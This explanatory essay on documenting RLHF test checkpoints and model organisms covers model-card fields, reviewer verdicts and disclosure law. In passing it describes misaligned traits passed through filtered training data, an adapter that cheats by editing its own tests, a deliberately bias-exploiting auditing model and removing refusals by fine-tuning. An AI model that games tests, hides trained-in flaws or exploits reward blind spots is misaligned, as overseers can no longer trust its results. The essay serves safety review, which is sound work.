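If someone mistook an organism for an ordinary model, the damage could spread through its outputs as well as its weights. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model write sequences of numbers and removed every sequence containing a number with sinister associations, such as 666. Another model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned. Someone who used an unlabelled organism to generate training data could not rely on a filter to remove the data that transmits misalignment.

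The most important missing information is often a single sentence explaining why the checkpoint was trained. Without it, a later user of an ordinary trial run loses some time, but a tester examining a model organism may miss the flaw it was deliberately trained to have.

### Verdicts a reviewer can defend

None of these tests can justify an unqualified verdict of "safe", even when the model card is complete. For each of the following verdicts, the reviewer should state the intended use, the exact revision and the tests that support it.

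- **Unsafe for this use.** One serious failure that the reviewer can reproduce may be enough, and no information about training is necessary. A medical assistant that recommends a dangerous dose in response to an ordinary question is unsafe whatever its reward was.
- **Less safe than its starting model.** This requires the right starting model and the same prompts, settings and judge for both. It is a claim about the checkpoint's behaviour, and doesn't establish that the owner intended the change.
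- **No failures found within stated limits.** For example: "No harmful answers to 300 independent requests for cooking advice, so the failure rate on such requests is probably below 1%." The verdict doesn't extend to code, other languages or later saves.
- **Acceptable for this use, with conditions.** This suits uses where the worst plausible fault would do little harm, perhaps because a person reads every answer or the model runs on an isolated machine. The safeguards have to work even if the model has a flaw that the tests missed.
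- **Not assessable for this use.** This is the right verdict when a missing fact could change the decision and the reviewer can't make up for it with a feasible number of tests. The reviewer should name the fact, so that the owner knows what to supply.

A rating of "not assessable" doesn't mean a checkpoint is unsafe, and reviewers shouldn't automatically give that rating to every checkpoint without a card. If every plausible reward, purpose and training stage would lead to the same decision, the reviewer can make that decision.

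The hacker-test adapter described earlier could get two verdicts, depending on its use. It would be rated acceptable for study on an isolated machine, where cheating on a test harms nobody. It would be rated not assessable for unsupervised programming work in which the model can edit its own tests, because the owner may have rewarded or penalised cheating. If the owner replied that they had penalised cheating during the run, the reviewer could give the model a few hundred programming tasks with an easy way to cheat, and replace the second verdict with an upper bound on how often it cheats.

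## Writing an adequate card, and who can require one

The reviewer of the hacker-test adapter needed one sentence from its owner saying whether the run had rewarded or penalised cheating. Many of the gaps described so far are about as small. The owner could have filled them in a minute on the day of the upload, but a stranger may never be able to.

### A minimum card for a test checkpoint

Ten fields are enough for a test checkpoint. The last column shows which entries training software could record and which need a person.

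| Field | What to write | Why a reader needs it | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status and purpose | Whether this is a trial, an abandoned run or a finished model, and what the owner wanted to find out | Users know what to expect, and testers know what to look for | Person |
| Base model and revision | The starting model and the reference model, each with its exact version | A comparison with the wrong model gives wrong results | Software |
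| Data and revision | The prompts and preference pairs, with versions, filters and length limits | Retraining needs the same data, and the data suggests what to test | Software, except the reason for any filter |
| Reward source | The reward model or rule, the text it can see and the behaviour the owner wanted | Nobody can identify the reward from the weights | Software for the name or code, a person for the aim |
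| Method and settings | PPO, DPO or another method, β, learning rate, batch size and library versions | Defaults differ between programs and change over time | Software |
| Step and seed | The step reached, the planned length, the seed and the outcome of any other runs | Behaviour changes during training, and some seeds fail | Software, except the other runs |
| Code commit | The exact version of the training script | The script settles details that nobody thought to list | Software |
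| Tests run and not run | Prompts, number of answers, judge and results, then the uses that nobody has tested | Readers can tell a good result from a missing one | Software for the results, a person for the gaps |
| Known or intended faults | What goes wrong, how often, and anything that triggers it | Ordinary tests can miss a rare or deliberate fault | Person |
| Contact | A person or page for questions | Some questions only the owner can answer | Person |

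Revisions matter because an owner can replace the files in a Hub repository without changing its name. Each upload has its own identifier, and the first seven characters are normally enough to identify the version.

The reward field should give more than the reward model's name. In the disputed study of misleading answers, the crucial fact was that the reward model was never given the story. Some developers also retrain the reward model between rounds of reinforcement learning, using the newest answers. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that this can reinforce errors, because the model exploits a blind spot in the reward model and the resulting answers are then used for retraining. The card for a checkpoint from such a run should also give the round.

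Training software has most of this information in memory during the run. TRL's automatic cards leave out β and the seed, though the program has both values. A small change to the card template would add them for everyone who uses the library. The card should print the values even when they are defaults.

A starting model that the user loads from a folder is harder to record, because the program has only the folder's path. The program could still calculate a hash of the weight file, a short code that changes if any of the weights do. Anyone who suspected that the starting model was a particular public model could then check whether the hashes matched.

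Only a person can state the purpose of a run, the behaviour the owner wanted, the uses that were not tested and any faults that were intended. Safety reviewers need these entries most. An upload program could include a short question about each and print "not stated" wherever the user skipped one.

### A filled-in example

Everything in this card is invented, including the repositories and the results.

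- **Status and purpose:** Unfinished test of whether a length penalty stops PPO from making Reddit summaries longer. Not meant for any other use.
- **Base model:** `example-lab/tldr-sft-1b`, revision `4c1e09a`, an SFT version of Pythia-1B. The reference model is the same revision.
- **Data:** 80,000 posts from `example-lab/reddit-posts`, revision `91b7d2e`, leaving out posts of more than 500 tokens. Each prompt ends in "TL;DR:" with no space after it.
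- **Reward:** `example-lab/tldr-reward-1b`, revision `0fa63c8`, which reads the whole post and the summary. The program subtracts 0.02 for each token beyond 40. Any summary without an end marker scores −1.
- **Method:** PPO with β 0.05, learning rate 0.000003, 512 summaries per update and at most 53 tokens per summary. `config.yaml` has the other settings and the library versions.
- **Step and seed:** Step 300 of a planned 800, seed 42. A run with seed 43 collapsed into repeated words at step 210.
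- **Code:** Commit `7d20b5f` of `example-lab/ppo-length`, with no local changes.
- **Tests run:** One summary of each of 300 new posts. The judge, `example-lab/judge-8b`, preferred 171 of them (57%) to the SFT model's. Average length was 33 tokens, against 31 for the SFT model. `outputs.json` has all 600 summaries.
- **Not tested:** Harmful requests, other kinds of text, other languages, human readers.
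- **Faults:** 19 of the 300 summaries left out the question in the post. No intended faults.
- **Contact:** The repository's discussion page.

This is about as long as the median card on the Hub. From the counts, a reader can calculate that the true preference rate is probably between 51% and 63%, so the improvement over the SFT model may be very small. The collapsed run is a useful warning to anyone planning to repeat the experiment with one seed. A reviewer can also see that nobody has sent this model a harmful request.

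Someone who uploads fifty trial runs may find even this too much work. One card for the whole experiment would be enough, with a line for each checkpoint listing what differs, such as the step and the seed.

Chae and colleagues discuss the broader objection that compulsory disclosure is expensive and often helps nobody, which critics have raised about nutrition labels and privacy notices. They reply that people who build on open models have more technical knowledge than ordinary consumers. That is a reason to expect readers to benefit, but it doesn't reduce the work for the hobbyist who has to write the card. Their other suggestion, to limit the card to the items needed to put readers on notice, is more helpful here.

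### Private, gated and deleted repositories

An owner who only wants a backup can use a private repository, which only the owner and chosen colleagues can open. The Transformers training program has a setting for this. It is the simplest choice for a run that nobody else needs, though the owner may still need the missing notes a year later. It also prevents outsiders from examining the checkpoint. Researchers who re-examined the study of misleading answers could trace the preference for "B" to the SFT stage only because that checkpoint was public.

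Gated access lets anyone read a model's page but requires visitors to share their contact details, and sometimes wait for the owner's approval, before they can download the files. This suits a model with a flaw that could cause harm if someone used it carelessly. The model still needs a card, because approved users need to know what they have, and any of them could upload an ungated copy elsewhere.

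Deleting a model stops downloads from its page but doesn't remove existing copies. It can also leave people with adapters they can't use because the base model is gone, and if the page carried the only warning about a deliberate flaw, the remaining copies circulate without it. An owner who wants to withdraw such a model can instead delete the weight files and keep the card up, with the date and reason for withdrawal.

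### A real release: the auditing-game replication

The public copy of Anthropic's auditing-game model is a fair test of the minimum card because Sheshadri and colleagues released it, along with its training data, for other researchers to study. Their post begins with the model's purpose and deliberate flaw, names Llama 3.3 70B Instruct as the base model, and describes the three training stages in order.

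The post explains the reward unusually clearly. For each prompt, the model wrote six answers, four with instructions to exploit the biases and two without. Each answer's reward was the number of biases that a classifier found both relevant to the conversation and present in the answer. The two highest-scoring answers became the preferred ones in the DPO data, and the two lowest became the rejected ones. The post includes the classifier's prompts but not the name of the model that ran them. This gap matters little because anyone can download the finished preference pairs.

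The post gives a LoRA rank of 256, a batch size of 32, and learning rates of 0.00002 for the document training and 0.0000005 for each round of DPO. It doesn't give β, the seed, the number of training steps, the revision of the base model, or the reference model for either round of DPO. A reader would have to assume that the reference was the natural choice, the model as it stood before that round.

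Anyone repeating the run would therefore have the right data but would have to guess how long to train and how strongly to keep the model close to its reference model, even though the missing settings would fit on one line.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained a new adapter at each stage and then added the adapters together. The sum of three rank-256 adapters can have a rank of up to 768, so a person inspecting the files could find a rank that doesn't match the stated one even if nothing is wrong.

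An auditor needs almost none of these settings. The post covers the purpose, the data, the flaw and the tests, including 100 prompts for each of ten biases and 100 automated attempts to extract a confession at each stage. It is far more useful for safety review than almost any card described earlier, but it doesn't give quite enough detail to repeat the work exactly.

### Longer templates

A finished model needs a fuller card, and two published templates take different approaches. Hugging Face designed its template to describe almost any kind of model. The safety card that Chae and colleagues proposed in 2026 is for open-weight models and focuses on where a model's behaviour came from.

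| | Hugging Face template | Safety card |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Name and link, optional | Name and exact version |
| Influence of other models | – | Models that wrote training data, served as teachers or judged answers |
| Training data | One or two sentences, ideally with a link to the dataset's card | Sources, filtering and copyright checks |
| Feedback | – | Human or AI, with the name of the AI model |
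| β, seed and training step | – | – |
| Safety tests | Optional free text | Results for five kinds of harmful request, with the number of prompts and the judge |
| Untested areas | – | A separate list |
| Energy use | Five fields | – |

Neither template has a place for β, the seed or the training step, so an owner could complete both and still leave out facts needed to repeat the run. Hugging Face's template has no field for a reward model, though it has five for estimating carbon emissions. It also links to a *Model Release Checklist*, but this is for people who are "getting ready to publish", and someone halfway through a PPO run usually hasn't reached that stage.

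Chae and colleagues recommend all but one section of the safety card for every open-weight model. Most of the card's dozens of tick-boxes would be irrelevant to a one-billion-weight summariser, but three of its entries would improve any test card: the exact version of the base model, a list of what nobody has tested, and a notice that the results apply only to this checkpoint. The notice also requires anyone who fine-tunes the model to update or replace the card. The refusal experiments described earlier support that rule.

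A long form is easier to fill in for show. One tick-box is for resisting requests to play an unrestricted character, and an owner could tick it after trying one such request. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which critics call "safetywashing", and want disclosure to focus on real safety outcomes. But their form has spaces for the number of prompts, the judge and the date, so a reader can at least notice when those are empty.

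Owners also choose which results to publish and may overstate them, as most did in the study of sentiment models. Chae and colleagues suggest outside audits, platform checks and community tests. A trial checkpoint will rarely be audited, so saving its outputs is a more realistic safeguard. Anyone who doubts the 57% in the invented card can rescore the 600 summaries without running either model.

Other details could help an attacker, such as the safety card's entries for the most effective way around a model's safeguards and the effort it takes. Keeping these secret achieves little for a weak test checkpoint, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning. A method that also works on a widely used base model is more serious, and the owner should tell that model's developer before publishing the method. The public card can give the kind of fault and the failure rate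 but leave out the prompts.

If a model organism's card fully describes its flaw, auditors who read it can't do a blind audit. The owner can instead put a plain warning on the front page and the description in a separate file.

### Cards that language models write

Having a language model write the card would save a developer most of the work. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, tested this on 48 popular models. Their program read each model's repository files and any associated paper, then wrote a card with up to 34 sections. Two other language models checked every section against the files it cited, and a third settled disagreements.

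The checkers found no errors in 26 of the cards (54%). The other 22 had one to three wrong sections each. About 60% of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size or learning rate. Another 23% were guesses, including a claim about a model's language specialisation based on its name. Some of the remaining errors came from contradictory sources. For BLOOM, a large multilingual model, the configuration file gives a vocabulary of 250,880 tokens and the paper gives 250,680.

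Toma and colleagues did not manually check the passages that the language models had marked as wrong, so the error rate is the language models' estimate. The sample also favoured the program, because it excluded fine-tuned models and included only models with an existing card of at least 1,000 words.

The results without the papers are a better guide to test checkpoints, because a typical RLHF upload has no paper. When the researchers withheld the papers for the 26 models that had one, the program could no longer explain the choice of training data for any of them, and it left the name of the training data blank for 17.

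*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten language models on a larger benchmark of 2,541 models and datasets. The best one, working from papers alone, left out about 21% of the fields in the reference model cards. Adding the code repository and the Hub page made almost no difference to the quality, so the model was evidently failing to find or use information it already had. Across the ten models, fields such as ethical considerations were the hardest to fill. The reference cards were largely machine-written, although human annotators rated a sample of them and generally scored them well above unedited drafts.

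Newer language models will probably find more of the information in the files, but they can't recover a β that nobody recorded. A plausible wrong value is worse than a blank, because readers who see a blank know to ask. Zhang and colleagues recommend treating generated cards as drafts for a person to check. For a test checkpoint, a sensible rule would be to let the program copy values from logs and settings files, with the file name beside each one, and leave the other fields for the owner to fill in.

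### What the law requires

The two main laws on large AI models probably don't apply to an ordinary test upload. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act's accompanying code of practice includes a documentation form, which Chae and colleagues describe as a kind of model card.

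Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties if their weights, architecture and usage information are public. As Chae and colleagues point out, developers can often satisfy this condition by publishing a model card. The exemption therefore gives them a reason to have a card, but it may be enough for the card to describe the network and how to run it, without saying what the reward was. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose a systemic risk, which the Act presumes of models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

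Charging for a model can also end the exemption. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines*, this applies even if the licence is free for private use and only businesses must pay. Collecting personal data in return for access also counts as charging, unless the data is used only for security. A provider who requires sign-ups to build a mailing list could therefore lose the exemption.

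The owner of a fine-tuned checkpoint usually isn't a provider. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), summarised in its *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one third of the original training compute.

Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 18 trillion tokens, the figure Alibaba gives for Qwen2.5, and someone else fine-tunes it on 10 million. If every token takes the same amount of compute, one third of the original compute is equivalent to 6 trillion tokens, 600,000 times as many as the fine-tuning run used. PPO takes more compute per token, but even if it took 100 times as much, the run would still be too small by a factor of 6,000.

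A modifier who can't find out or estimate the compute used to train the original model can use a fixed figure instead. According to the law firm Freshfields, that figure is one third of 10²³ operations, or one third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training a seven-billion-weight model on 10 million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly 1/80,000 of the lower figure.

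The threshold spares hobbyists a lot of paperwork, but compute is a poor measure of how much a run changes a model's safety. A developer could weaken a widely used model's refusals with a run as short as those in the refusal experiments, which would use hundreds of thousands of times less compute than the threshold.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is aimed at much larger developers. According to Chae and colleagues, it requires companies to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenues above $500 million. They note that only a few closed models are known or expected to exceed that compute threshold, so the law doesn't apply to most open-weight models, let alone test versions of them.

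### What conferences and Hugging Face can require

Conferences have more power over researchers because they can reject papers. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, rejects submissions without review if they lack its checklist on reproducibility, transparency, ethics and effects on society. The checklist's guidance lists releasing a checkpoint as one way to support reproducibility, along with providing code, data and detailed instructions.

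A checkpoint alone isn't enough to repeat the training. Other checklist items, about training details and the documentation of new models, should cover the rest. But authors may answer "no" if they give a reason, and reviewers have limited time to inspect a repository. The conference could make the item more useful by asking for the checkpoint's revision and a card that lists its reward, β and training step.

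Even a strict checklist would reach only checkpoints that accompany a paper, which tend to be better documented already. Only Hugging Face has direct influence over all the others on the Hub, and it relies mainly on encouragement and help rather than requiring cards. In *Add model card and metadata*, a staff member, nielsr, offered a card to the owner of a repository linked to a paper on training with several rewards. The proposed additions were tags for the software library and task, links to the paper and code, and a citation. These would make the model easier to find, but the owner would still have to supply the base model's revision, the data and the training settings.

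Chae and colleagues suggest firmer measures for platforms, such as asking users to acknowledge safety information before downloading, giving well-documented models more prominence, and restricting or removing models with a record of misuse. Prominence would give owners little reason to document backups, since they aren't looking for users. Requiring cards might just produce more blank templates. A more promising rule would make new repositories start out private unless the owner answers the four questions that software can't. Owners could still type nonsense, but they wouldn't publish a series of unexplained checkpoints by accident.

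Any such decision may fall to a new owner, because Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, as Axios reported on 3 September in *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026). By late October, the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). The sale had not closed by 4 December, and the target was the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

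Nvidia has promised to keep the Hub open to models from every developer and says it can help improve safety and model evaluation there. Its announcement doesn't mention model cards. Nvidia is the Hub's largest contributor of open models, with more than 500, so any new rule on cards would apply to its own uploads.
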